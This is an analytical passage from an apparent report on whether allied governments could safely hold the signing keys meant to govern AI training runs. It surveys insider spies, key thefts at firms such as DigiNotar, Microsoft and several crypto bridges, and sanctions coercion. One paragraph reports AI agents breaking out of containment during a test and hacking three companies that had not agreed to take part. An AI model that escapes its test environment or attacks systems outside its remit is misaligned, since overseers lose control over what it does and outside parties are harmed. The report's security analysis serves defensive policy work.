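The closest precedent for stealing a key is the case of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He recruited others with access when he was about to leave the navy, and the operation lasted until the FBI arrested him in 1985, after his former wife reported him. Walker could photograph the printed key lists. A modern signing device can hold a key without ever releasing it, so an insider might have to use the device in place, but routine access would still be enough to forge an approval.

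Günter Guillaume, an East German agent, joined the West German chancellery in 1970 and became a personal aide to Chancellor Willy Brandt. Brandt resigned in 1974, soon after Guillaume's arrest. An aide like him could not sign for the government, but he could learn what it was likely to decide and perhaps delay or slant the advice that reached the chancellor.

The table lists these cases with several others. The last column is a judgement about someone in a similar post in a government that held a key.

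| Spy | Post | Length of spying | How he came to light | Likely reach in a keyholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Maclean, Britain | Senior diplomat | About 16 years | Decrypted Soviet messages | Information, perhaps the decision |
| Kim Philby, Britain | Head of MI6's anti-Soviet section | About 10 years in MI6 | Suspicion after two fellow spies fled | Information about investigations |
| Heinz Felfe, West Germany | Head of the BND's Soviet counter-espionage section | About 10 years | A defector's tip | Information about investigations |
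| Günter Guillaume, West Germany | Aide to the chancellor | About 4 years in the chancellery | Old East German radio messages | The decision |
| John Walker, United States | Navy communications specialist | About 17 years | His former wife | The key |
| Rainer Rupp, NATO | Official at headquarters | About 12 years at NATO | East German files and a defector | Information about several keyholders |
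| Aldrich Ames, United States | CIA counterintelligence officer | About 9 years | A joint CIA and FBI inquiry | Information about investigations |
| Robert Hanssen, United States | FBI counterintelligence agent | About 21 years, with breaks | A Russian file that the FBI bought | Information about investigations |
| Herman Simm, Estonia | Head of security at the defence ministry | 12 years | A Russian handler | Possibly the key |
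| Jeffrey Delisle, Canada | Naval intelligence officer | More than 4 years | A tip from the FBI | Information, including allies' secrets |
| Markus R., Germany | BND employee | 6 years | His own email offer to Russia | Information |
| Swedish Security Service employee | Posts there and in the armed forces | Nearly 10 years | An inquiry by his former service | Information |
| Carsten L., Germany (accused, on trial) | Supervisor in BND signals intelligence | Weeks | An allied intercept | Information |

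In more than half of these cases, the lead came from an ally, a defector, or the other side's own messages and files. Ordinary vetting apparently caught none of them. A poorly defended ally may therefore be safer inside an alliance than alone, because its partners sometimes see what its enemies have obtained. This also means other governments may learn of a compromised key before the keyholder does.

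### How long a spy stays hidden

The length of the spying matters because an adversary can use a well-placed agent at any time until somebody catches him. Suppose that a hostile service places an agent in the office that looks after an ally's key once every 20 years on average. Suppose also that the recruitments happen at random and that each agent lasts 10 years. The average number of agents in the office at any moment is then 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, and the probability that at least one is there is

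1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

If the ally found each agent within a year, the average would fall to 0.05 and the probability to about 5%. The ally could get the same reduction by making agents ten times as hard to recruit, but that is probably more difficult. Faster detection helps less if the agent has copied the key, because the ally must then also replace the key, and it may not know that a copy exists.

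These rates are invented. The table can't supply real ones because it contains well-known cases, and long-serving spies in important posts are more likely to become well known. It also leaves out every spy who retired undetected.

### Recent convictions

In 2026 a Vienna court convicted Egisto Ott, a former officer of Austria's domestic intelligence agency, of spying for Russia. He received 49 months in prison, but his lawyer announced an appeal, so the verdict was not final. According to Vindobona's *Vienna Espionage Thriller*, three senior interior ministry officials dropped their work phones in the water during a boat trip in 2017. The phones went to Ott's agency for data recovery, and the jury found that he had passed their data to Moscow. It also found that he had sold the FSB a laptop containing another EU country's intelligence for €20,000.

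Signing devices will also break and need repair. A government could choose its signing officials carefully and then hand a broken device to a technician with much weaker vetting. Ott's laptop also shows that one state's secrets can leak through another state's employee.

A German court sentenced Jian Guo to nearly five years in prison in 2025 for spying for China. Guo had been an aide to Maximilian Krah, then a member of the European Parliament. The court found that Guo had worked for Chinese intelligence since 2007, according to Daily Sabah's *Ex-aide to German far-right MEP jailed nearly 5 years for spying*. Guo denied spying. The court heard that he had passed on hundreds of documents. DW reports that on one trip to China he gave an intelligence officer a USB stick of parliamentary documents, some of them marked as sensitive.

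Krah testified that he had shared his own password with Guo, which opened documents reserved for members, as Table.Media's *Spying for China* reported. A key could be exposed the same way if a busy minister gave an aide the signing card and its code. The chip would accept the aide's signature, and the government's records might show that the minister had approved it.

Sweden's case shows that even a security service can employ a spy. The Swedish Security Service acknowledged in *Two individuals charged with gross espionage* (2022) that one of the accused had worked there in 2014 and 2015, after a job in the armed forces. According to the Swedish Prosecution Authority, the court found that he and a second man had spied for the GRU, Russian military intelligence, for nearly ten years. One received a life sentence and the other nine years and ten months.

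Other spies volunteer. In May 2023, Thomas H., a captain in the German military's procurement office, approached the Russian consulate in Bonn with internal documents and offered more. Newsday reported that he was sentenced to three and a half years. An office like his might well buy or maintain a government's signing devices, so one volunteer there could give an adversary details of the equipment before the government used it.

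Many convictions under espionage and sabotage laws involve nobody with government access. A Munich court sentenced Dieter S. to six years for helping to plan attacks on railways and military sites (Arab News, *German-Russian jailed for six years in Munich sabotage trial*, 2025). A Stuttgart court convicted one Ukrainian and acquitted two others over parcels containing GPS trackers, which prosecutors linked to a Russian sabotage plan (n-tv, *Oberlandesgericht verurteilt Ukrainer wegen Agententätigkeit*, 2026). Both cases are evidence of Russian activity in Germany, but they provide little evidence that Russia could reach a key held by the German government.

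### Espionage convictions across Europe

In *Espionage by Europeans*, Michael Jonsson of the Swedish Defence Research Agency used court convictions from 2010 to 2021 to study who spied against European members of NATO and the EU, what motivated them and how the authorities caught them (Jonsson, 2024). Most earlier studies covered single cases, mainly from English-speaking countries, and Jonsson adapted the approach of larger American studies. An earlier version with Jakob Gustafsson covered 62 people, 42 of whom had been convicted. In its account of that version, the agency described the known cases as the tip of an iceberg (Swedish Defence Research Agency, 2022).

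*"Spies Among Us"*, a 2026 update published by FOI (Lindskog and colleagues), uses open sources to cover 70 spies convicted in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. Nordic Defence Sector reports that Russia was behind about two-thirds of the cases and China was behind six. According to a secondary summary by Breached.Company, Russia was behind 47 cases, and 41 of the 70 spies received money.

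The most common method in FOI's material was photography, of subjects ranging from parliament buildings to shipments of defence equipment. A person can photograph many of these from the street. The figure of 70 is therefore much larger than the number of spies who had penetrated a government in a way that would threaten a key, though the number of undiscovered spies is unknown. Three Swedish intelligence and security services commissioned the study, presumably to learn about espionage in general, for which street photography matters more than it does here.

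The Baltic states, especially Estonia, had the most convictions, and western European countries had fewer. But with an average of only 3.5 convictions per country over 17 years, chance alone could produce large differences. Even if all 20 countries had the same underlying rate, about 94% of them would be expected to record between one and seven convictions. Differences of that size are not enough to conclude that one ally is more secure than another.

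### Why convictions can't rank the allies

Estonia has convicted too many Russian spies for chance to explain the total. *Russia's Espionage in Estonia* (2019), by the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, counted 20 convictions since 2009 in a country of about 1.3 million people. ICDS may have used different criteria from FOI, so the 20 can't simply be treated as a share of FOI's 70. The total is still remarkable, because ICDS found very few convictions following Russian intelligence blunders in the United States, Britain and other NATO countries.

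The number of convictions in a country depends on how many spies it has, how many of them it finds, and how many of those it takes to court:

convictions = spies × share found × share of those convicted

Suppose one ally has 10 spies in its government, finds eight and convicts all of them. Another has 20, finds five, quietly dismisses or expels four, and convicts one. The first ally has eight times as many convictions, but it has only two spies left in its government, while the second still has 15.

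ICDS puts Estonia closer to the first ally. It attributes the convictions to suitable laws, skilled agencies and the will to use both. Estonia's Internal Security Service, KAPO, describes public prosecution as a way to deter other recruits. *Europe is split over how to thwart Putin's spies* (Fitzwilliam, 2024) reports that the Baltic states and Finland act boldly against Russian espionage, while other governments are more hesitant. A hesitant government will have fewer spy cases on public record, however many spies work in its ministries.

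This doesn't prove that Estonia is well protected. It borders Russia and has a large Russian-speaking population, so it may face more attempts. Its service also doesn't find every spy quickly. Fitzwilliam describes Viacheslav Morozov, a professor at Estonia's leading university who spied for Moscow for 14 years. Public records can also lag behind events. BuzzFeed News reported on four Russian spies whose convictions KAPO disclosed in an annual report. They were among ten people over two and a half years whose cases had not been fully public before.

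A conviction is still useful evidence if it concerns a particular post. Simm's case shows that Russia could keep an agent in charge of a NATO member's secrets for years. That would be relevant to how Estonia should guard a key, even if Estonia now has one of the best counterintelligence services in Europe. But a lack of convictions doesn't show that a government has no spies, because it might not have found them or might have preferred to deal with them in private.

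#### Does size or experience help?

Small and new allies may not be the weakest. Britain, the United States and Canada have shared secrets for decades as members of the Five Eyes, and they wrote or adapted many of the procedures that newer allies had to adopt when they joined NATO. All three still appear in the table, so long experience evidently did not keep spies out of their most sensitive offices, although it may have helped to find some of them.

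Small states are still a concern because one person in a small ministry may control clearances, storage and liaison with allies, as Simm did, and recruiting that one person can compromise all three. A large government can divide this work and rotate staff, but it also has many more cleared people, any of whom could be a spy. If only a dozen officials have access to a key, the size of the civil service matters much less than how the government selects and monitors those officials.

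To compare its members, an alliance would do better to look at how each one guards a small, valuable secret. It could ask how many people have access, whether anyone can act alone, how the government would notice misuse, and who detected the last serious penetration. The answers would still be incomplete, and some would come from officials who might, like Simm, be spies themselves.

### Vetting and espionage law

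Governments usually defend against insiders by vetting them, which means checking their backgrounds before giving them access to secrets. Vetting has worked poorly in these cases. Carsten L. held a clearance, the Swedish spy had worked for the service that hunts spies, and Simm was in charge of other people's access. Checks at hiring also can't detect someone who decides to spy ten years later, for money or out of resentment.

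Germany has been tightening its security vetting. BND staff now undergo additional checks, DW reported when the trial of Carsten L. opened. A bill in the Bundestag to amend the federal vetting law provides for more internet research on applicants and stronger protection against sabotage. The bill puts the extra cost to the intelligence services and two other federal bodies at up to €22.565 million a year, a modest sum for a state that might hold a key to some of the most valuable computers in the world. A military security act from January 2026, the *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Militärischen Sicherheit in der Bundeswehr* (Bundesgesetzblatt), also amended the vetting law.

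Japan was later to introduce security clearances. A law in force since 2014 lets the government vet people who handle designated secrets in defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counterterrorism, and punishes leaks with up to ten years in prison. Another law, in force since May 2025, extends clearances to economic security information, such as details of critical infrastructure and supply chains, and so covers many more company employees. The wider coverage matters if a Japanese key would depend on equipment from private firms. Japan still had no general offence of espionage when the newer law took effect.

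South Korea's Criminal Act long punished espionage only on behalf of an "enemy state", which in practice meant North Korea. Prosecutors who caught someone spying for another country had to rely on other statutes, such as those on military or industrial secrets, so counts of espionage convictions under the Act leave out those cases. Lawmakers have pursued an amendment to cover foreign countries in general. In January 2024 South Korea transferred the power to investigate North Korean espionage from its intelligence service to the police, which critics feared would lose the service's experience and foreign contacts.

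Penalties for espionage vary widely. Austria's maximum is five years, according to Vindobona. Sweden's is six years for the ordinary offence (The Moscow Times, 2021) and life for gross espionage. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 allows a life sentence for passing protected information to a foreign power. It isn't clear that longer sentences deter spies who expect never to be caught, but a low maximum lets a hostile service pay an agent less for the risk. The FSB allegedly paid €450,000 for nine documents and some answers, and a signature that released a forbidden training run would be worth far more.

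Which country an espionage law protects may matter more than how long a prison sentence it carries. Ott's offence was secret intelligence activity to the detriment of Austria. An official who misused his country's key might do most of the damage abroad, by stopping a lawful run in the United States or helping to approve a dangerous one, and his own country might even benefit. Laws that protect only the official's own state would cover such a case poorly. Before handing out keys, the allies would need each member to make unauthorised signing a crime in itself, whichever country it harmed.

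## How well have signing keys withstood hackers?

An adversary can also get a government's signature without recruiting anyone inside it. A hacker who copies a key can sign with it from anywhere, and one who takes over the computer that sends requests to a signing device can sign without copying the key. The evidence comes from keys used for other purposes, such as authenticating websites, accessing government email and releasing money.

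### DigiNotar and the weakest certificate authority

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, which is a statement that a certain public key belongs to that site, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Each browser carries a list of authorities, and in 2011 it would normally accept a certificate for any site from any authority on the list. An adversary therefore needed only the weakest authority's key, as in the nine-state example when any one ally can approve alone.

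The Dutch company DigiNotar was on those lists, and it also signed certificates for the Dutch government's online services. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in at DigiNotar in *Black Tulip*. The intruder got into the company's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the part of the network that held the signing servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and believed by the end of the month that it had contained the problem.

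DigiNotar had missed a certificate for google.com. Somebody used it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran. The interception worked even on users who had never heard of DigiNotar. The certificate came to light on 28 August, when its contents were made public.

DigiNotar had the kind of equipment that an ally might buy to protect its key. It kept its private keys in a heavily secured room, inside a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key. Staff activated each key with a smartcard. But the intruder had taken over all eight servers that could request signatures from the module, and log entries suggest that some keys stayed active to sign routine lists automatically. The module then signed whatever the intruder sent it. The smartcard for one group of keys, which were used for electronic payments, reportedly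 stayed in a vault throughout. Without an active key, the intruder could not have issued certificates in that group's name.

The investigators found 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs, which were on the compromised servers. An ally in this position could not tell its partners how many approvals an adversary had forged.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues found several traces that pointed to a perpetrator in Iran. They did not name the Iranian government, although the press speculated about its involvement, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

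The makers of the main browsers then stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. This disrupted Dutch government services, and DigiNotar went bankrupt, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. A forgery can therefore also lead to legitimate activity being blocked. If an alliance with a unanimity rule suspected that one ally's key had been stolen, it would have to keep trusting that key or stop every new run until the ally had a replacement. With a six-of-nine rule, it could revoke the key at once and carry on with six of the remaining eight, although an adversary could then block new runs by keeping only three of those eight from signing.

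### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had a Microsoft signing key. It used the key to make tokens, the digital passes that identify a user to a mail server, so it did not need the victims' passwords. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government.

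Even after the key was stolen, two safeguards should have kept it from opening business and government accounts. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced keys of this type by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. Nothing alerted the responsible staff that an old key was still in service. The key was also meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the software that checked tokens let those signed with it open business and government accounts too.

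Both failures could recur in a system for controlling AI chips. An older chip might still accept a key that an ally has since replaced. A chip might also let a key meant only for renewing licences change the list of signers.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert that its security staff had written to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had produced false alarms before, but the staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June. By then the group had been in some mailboxes for at least six weeks and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

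Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, and nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. An ally that can't explain how its key was stolen can't be sure that a new one is safer, because the thief may be able to take it the same way. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and noted that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. Even so, Microsoft is one of the world's largest software companies, and it is hard to assume that all nine governments would do better.

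The inquiry also reports that industry researchers link Storm-0558 to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. The thieves took secret keys behind SecurID tokens, which tens of millions of people used to log in. A similar theft from a maker of signing devices would expose every ally that used them.

### South Korea's government certificates

South Korea is one of MacAskill's nine proposed founders. Its civil servants exchange documents through a system called Onnara, which they log in to with government-issued certificates. On 17 October 2025 the interior ministry and the National Intelligence Service confirmed that hackers had broken into Onnara. According to the Korea Herald's *E-government holes* (2025), the hackers used government certificates to get through the remote-access network and read data in Onnara from September 2022 to July 2025. They had obtained about 650 certificates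 and the passwords of 12 users.

The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea's Government but Was It Really North Korea?* (2025) describes thousands of certificates in the leaked material. The ministry's figure may include only the officials it could identify, or the ministry and the article may define a certificate differently.

A ministry official told Asia Business Daily that most of the certificates had expired and that the ministry had disabled the few valid ones on 13 August. Only three were still valid, according to Lokmat Times' *South Korea tightens security measures after detecting signs of hacking*. But a certificate that had expired by 2025 may well have worked in 2022. The ministry presumed that the certificates had leaked through carelessness from officials' computers outside the government network.

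An official's login certificate is much less valuable than a state's key to AI compute, which a government would presumably guard more closely. The slow detection is more worrying. The system recorded the intruders' many failed logins but issued no alert. The Korea Herald reported that the government had not established who the hackers were or what they had taken. If an ally can't tell whether China or North Korea has been in its network, its partners won't know which country a stolen key might benefit.

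### Ronin: five keys behind one company

Splitting a key should prevent such failures, since a thief who hacks one holder gets too few keys to sign. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from cryptocurrency, because k-of-n rules protect a great deal of money there and a hostile state keeps trying to steal it. BlockEden.xyz's *When Hackers Become Coworkers* (2026) puts North Korea's thefts in 2025 at $2.02 billion, from more than 30 incidents.

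Ronin is the network behind the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, a system that holds cryptocurrency on one network while people use a matching amount on another. Nine computers called validators each had a key, and the bridge paid out when five of them signed. On 23 March 2022, a hacker used five of these keys to withdraw 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar.

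The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine validators. A separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran the fifth that the hacker used. In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more traffic than it could handle, so Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody removed the permission. The hacker broke into Sky Mavis through one employee and used the old permission to get the fifth signature, as Ronin's *Back to Building* explains.

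Suppose every organisation involved had a 10% chance of being hacked in a year, a figure invented for illustration. If nine separate organisations had each held one key, the chance of losing at least five keys would have been about 0.09%. Because hacking Sky Mavis alone was enough to get five keys, the chance would have been 10%.

According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had set the threshold at only five because some validators lagged behind the network and could not always sign. After the theft, the company raised it to eight. In the same invented example, with the old permission still in place, the higher threshold would cut the chance of forgery from 10% to about 0.04%, because the hacker would also need three of the four other keys. But the chance that a hacker could block withdrawals would rise from 10% to about 15%, because any two missing keys would be enough to block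 them.

Sky Mavis, like Microsoft, had accepted weaker protection against forgery to avoid interruptions. An alliance would face the same pressure whenever an ally was slow to sign and left an expensive data centre idle. It might let the host state sign for that ally during a busy month and then, like Axie DAO, forget to withdraw the permission.

Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, when a user complained that a withdrawal had failed. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI attributed the theft to two North Korean groups, Lazarus and APT38, and valued it at $620 million. The US Treasury also blamed North Korea.

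### Harmony: a threshold of two

Harmony's Horizon bridge had five validators, but two signatures were enough to move money. In June 2022 a thief obtained two keys and took $100 million. Halborn's *Explained* reports that the keys were encrypted, so the thief must also have found a way around the encryption. The FBI later attributed the theft to Lazarus, according to The Record's *FBI*.

An investor had publicly warned in April that Harmony's bridge depended on very few signers and that compromising two would lead to a nine-figure loss. The Defiant's *Harmony Hit by $100M Hack in Latest Exploit of Cross-Chain Bridges* quotes the warning, which gives the rule as two of four. Harmony is the most straightforward of these cases because its threshold was low and the thief met it. The other three validators did nothing to prevent the forgery, since extra keyholders under such a rule only give a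 thief more keys to choose from.

### Bybit: signers who could not see what they were signing

In February 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, which as of April 2026 was still the largest theft of its kind on record. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that needed several people's signatures. The thieves compromised a developer's machine at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied the signing software, and changed what the software showed. The signers approved what looked like a legitimate transaction, and their valid signatures released the money to the thieves, who never stole the signers' keys. Investigators attributed the theft to North Korea.

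The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* also concludes that the code enforcing the signature rule worked as intended, and that the attackers obtained a forged approval by compromising the display the signers relied on. Because the signers all relied on the same display, requiring more signatures would only have added more people looking at the same false information.

A government would be particularly exposed to this kind of deception. A minister can't read a description of a training run in the form the chip checks, so someone has to translate it into words, and the minister approves the translation. If all nine allies used translation software from the host state, one altered program could mislead every government at once.

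### Drift: approvals that never expired

The cryptocurrency trading platform Drift lost an estimated $270 million to $286 million on 1 April 2026. A group called the Security Council had administrative control over the platform, and two of the council's five members could exercise that control together.

Drift traced the theft to a six-month operation. Coinspeaker's *Drift Says $270M Crypto Hack Was a Six-Month North Korean Intelligence Operation* (2026) describes how people claiming to work for a trading firm deposited more than $1 million of their own and held working sessions with Drift's contributors in several countries. By 23 March, at least two of the five signers had unknowingly approved transactions for the attacker. Signed transactions on Solana, the network Drift used, normally expire soon after signing, but these used a feature that kept them valid until the attacker submitted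 them.

On 27 March Drift moved to a new Security Council. This should have made the earlier approvals useless, but by 30 March the attacker apparently had two signers again, according to Security Affairs' *North Korea–linked hackers drain $285M from Drift in sophisticated attack*. Replacing keys doesn't help much against an adversary whom the keyholders trust. The new council's decisions also took effect without a waiting period. The Hacker News' *Drift Loses $285 Million* (2026) reported that the analysis firm TRM Labs called this the loss of Drift's last line of defence. On 1 April the attacker submitted the stored approvals and took control.

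Drift blamed a group affiliated with the North Korean state, and the analysis firm Elliptic found strong signs of the same, though neither attribution came from a government.

An alliance could face a slower version of this attack. An adversary might get one ally to approve a harmless-looking run while a friendly government was in office, another ally the following year, and so on until it had six approvals. Each government would remember approving something, but none would know that the adversary was keeping its signature to combine with the others.

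### Counting the real defences

The table compares each organisation's written rule with the defences an attacker actually had to beat. The third column is a judgement based on the accounts above.

| Case | Signatures required | Independent defences | Loss | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | One: Sky Mavis's network | About $620 million | North Korea, by the FBI and US Treasury |
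| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 | At most two: the protection of two keys | $100 million | North Korea, by the FBI |
| Bybit, 2025 | Several signers | One: the shared signing software | About $1.5 billion | North Korea |
| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | At most two: the caution of two signers | $270–286 million | North Korea, by Drift and Elliptic |

No attacker in these cases had to defeat more than two independent defences. The cases can't show that split keys usually fail, because organisations that were never robbed don't make the news, and a well-designed threshold may have protected some of them. No known theft required five or six separate break-ins, which is weak evidence in favour of thresholds whose members are independent. The number of keys is a poor guide to security until somebody has traced who runs each one, who supplies the equipment and who may sign for whom.

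These thefts are also easier to notice because money goes missing, and its owner finds out within days. A hostile intelligence service that had copied six governments' keys might wait years for the right moment to use them, and nothing would go missing in the meantime.

The cases provide little evidence about blocking, because a thief gains nothing by preventing a withdrawal, but a rival state that wanted to delay another country's AI programme would gain a great deal from it. The only blocking in these cases was accidental: validators could not keep up, and Sky Mavis shut a bridge after the theft and reopened it three months later, at the end of June.

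### Would governments with guarded sites do better?

A keyholder government could take precautions that a game company can't. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes the rooms where US agencies handle their most secret material. The rooms have thick walls and armed guards, their computers have no connection to outside networks, and visitors leave their phones at the door. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks. A government might sign only a few times a year, so it could spend a day on each signature.

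Protecting a key is also easier than protecting an AI model. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on securing model weights, told AI Frontiers that cryptographers have had decades of trial and error, and that a device can sign 100 million times without anyone extracting the key. By contrast, he knew of no reliable way to connect an AI model to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights.

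These precautions would probably have stopped the break-ins at Ronin and Harmony, where hackers reached the keys over ordinary company networks. They would help less against the kind of deception used on Bybit and Drift, because an adversary can alter a signing request before it enters the guarded room. DigiNotar's secured room did not help because the intruder could reach the signing servers over the network. A government that wanted to approve runs quickly might build a similar connection.

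The attackers would be stronger too. RAND's highest security level is meant to resist organisations with 1,000 or more people, including hackers, saboteurs and recruiters of spies. Such an organisation can attack one target for years in several ways at once, for instance by tampering with hardware before delivery while recruiting the target's staff as spies. North Korea spent six months and more than $1 million to rob Drift. A state that believed a signature would determine who controlled the most powerful AI systems could reasonably spend a thousand times as much.

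### How the allies' networks compare

Incidents in government networks give some idea of how quickly different keyholders notice an intruder. The US State Department noticed the misuse of Microsoft's key within weeks. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft a week later. South Korea took almost three years to notice the hackers in Onnara. In Japan, hackers spent up to nine months inside the agency that coordinates the country's cyber security. *Hackers infiltrated Japan's National Center of Incident Readiness and Strategy for Cybersecurity* (Paganini, 2023) reports that sources suspected China.

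These figures can't be used to rank the allies because, like espionage convictions, they cover only cases that were discovered. The US result also depended partly on which software licence the State Department had bought.

Official audits avoid some of this bias, because auditors can test systems that nobody is known to have attacked. But audit offices in different countries measure different things. One may count outdated systems while another checks whether agencies have adopted a list of recommended controls, so their percentages can't be compared. Most audits also cover ordinary ministries, and a country with badly protected tax records could still keep one signing device safe if it gave the job to a small, well-funded service.

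The weak ministries would matter if they were connected to something the allies shared. Hackers once phished diplomats in Cyprus to steal passwords for a network that carried diplomatic messages between EU member states. They read the messages for three years, according to BankInfoSecurity's *Hackers Intercepted EU Diplomatic Cables for 3 Years*, until a private security firm found copies on an open website. One careless diplomat could expose every member state's messages on that network. Keyholders would need a similar network to discuss proposed runs, and an adversary that could read it would know how each government intended to vote and what might change its vote.

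### What AI changes

AI agents can now carry out some intrusions themselves. In September 2026, agents based on Google's Gemini model broke out of containment during a test and hacked three companies that had not agreed to take part, according to CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents*, a list kept by a Washington think tank. The incident was partly the result of a badly prepared test, and Irregular, the firm that ran it, accepted responsibility for several mistakes. Breaking into three companies is also much easier than reaching a signing device in a guarded room.

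The most likely effect on keyholders is that attacks will become cheaper. If agents do work that used to need skilled people, an ally's precautions that were just good enough to deter an attacker may no longer be enough. Defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses first, and an automated monitor might well have noticed the repeated failed logins in Onnara. Whether attackers or defenders gain more will vary between allies, since a government that takes a year to buy new software will fall behind one that takes a month.

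A threshold magnifies the effect of any general change in attackers' skill. Suppose that AI doubled every ally's yearly chance of compromise in the nine-state example, to 4% for the strongest five, 20% for the middle three and 60% for the weakest. Under a six-of-nine rule, the chance that an adversary could block a run would rise about 13-fold, from 0.15% to 2%. The chance of forgery would rise about 58-fold, from 1.9 in a million to 1.1 in 10,000, because forgery requires six successful compromises. If AI instead helped defenders more and halved every probability, the risk of forgery would fall by a similar factor.

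That calculation leaves out common flaws, which AI could also make cheaper to find in widely used software and devices.

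## Can an ally be coerced into misusing its key?

An ally could protect its key from every spy and hacker and still misuse it under threat. Penetration works without the government's knowledge, whereas a coerced government still controls its key and knowingly does what the adversary wants because the consequences of refusing would be too severe. An approval given under threat therefore counts as forged, even though the government issued it.

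Vetting staff and replacing keys won't end a trade embargo. But a coerced government, unlike a penetrated one, knows about the threat and can tell its allies.

An adversary can threaten the allied state through trade, energy or military force, or threaten the officials who operate the signing device. It may not need threats if people loyal to the adversary take office lawfully.

### How often do sanctions work?

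Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, describe a dataset of 1,412 cases in which one or more states threatened or imposed sanctions to change another state's policy. The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success.

| Definition of success | All 1,412 cases | 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, wholly or partly | 27.2% | 37.5% |
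| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 40.8% | 56% |
| The sender achieves more of its goals than the target does | 32.2% | 44% |

Nearly half of the cases are pure trade disputes, which may be a poor guide to disputes over security. Under the broadest definition, 262 of the 576 successes came at the threat stage, before the sender imposed anything. Morgan and colleagues found their cases in newspapers and news archives, so the dataset leaves out successful threats that never became public, which could easily include a demand to withhold a signature.

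The data end in 2005, before China began using sanctions often. *Just Do It* (2024) lists 31 Chinese episodes between 1990 and 2023. China carried out 27 of them without officially acknowledging any as sanctions. In the other four, it openly threatened sanctions over US arms sales to Taiwan but did not impose them. The article attributes the secrecy largely to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, under which an open breach invites retaliation. China therefore tends to cite pests, technical problems or fire safety instead.

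CSIS's *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (2023) examined eight cases of Chinese coercion since 2010 and concluded that it "simply is not very effective". None of the eight did significant damage to the target's whole economy, though CSIS did not choose them at random. The Diplomat's *China's Coercion Is Most Effective Against Poorer Countries* (2023) analyzed 82 countries and found that rich ones resist better, partly because they sell China things it needs. Independent media also tend to turn the public against the coercer. MacAskill's nine proposed founders are all rich democracies, so they should resist better than average.

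### South Korea, Australia and Lithuania

In July 2016 South Korea and the United States announced that they would install THAAD, an American missile defence system, on South Korean soil. China objected that the radar could see into its territory and wanted the decision reversed. It cut tourism to South Korea and retaliated against Lotte, the conglomerate that had provided the site. Lotte lost the use of 87 of its 112 supermarkets in China, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Back to Normal?*. A South Korean institute estimated South Korea's total losses at $7.5 billion, or 0.5% of GDP, although one of its researchers later told Asia Times that the damage was very hard to measure.

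South Korea kept THAAD, but on 30 October 2017 it declared what became known as the "three noes": no more THAAD batteries, no part in a regional US missile defence network and no three-way alliance with the United States and Japan. China and South Korea agreed to restore relations the next day, and the pressure gradually eased, according to The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute*. CSDS (2023) reported that South Korea's closer cooperation with Washington and Tokyo had since made the declaration obsolete, and that China had not renewed its economic measures.

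Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19 in 2020. China then restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, beef, coal and other goods. Chinese officials also handed over a list of 14 grievances, including unfriendly reports in the Australian media, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Statement before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China*. The restrictions affected about A$20 billion of exports, according to the Australian Government's *Live rock lobster exports to China set to restart*. China had lifted nearly all of them by the end of 2024. AAP's *No quid pro quo for China trade breakthrough* reported that the Labor government said it had given nothing in return. But it had paused two WTO complaints while China reviewed its tariffs on barley and wine.

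Lithuania allowed a "Taiwanese Representative Office" to open in Vilnius in November 2021, although most EU countries use the name "Taipei". Lithuania then disappeared from China's customs system. Its exports to China in December were more than 90% lower than a year earlier, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU suspends WTO dispute with China over alleged economic coercion of Lithuania*. The European Commission says China also restricted imports from multinational companies that used Lithuanian parts, which gave businesses elsewhere in Europe a reason to lobby the Lithuanian government. At home, the opposition, former leaders and the president criticised the government, according to China Observers.

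Lithuania did not give in to China's pressure, and its foreign minister said in a November 2023 interview that the effective trade ban had ended (Taipei Times, 2023). When the EU later withdrew its WTO complaint, China was still restricting five categories of Lithuanian exports and two banks, according to Via Baltica's *Lithuania*.

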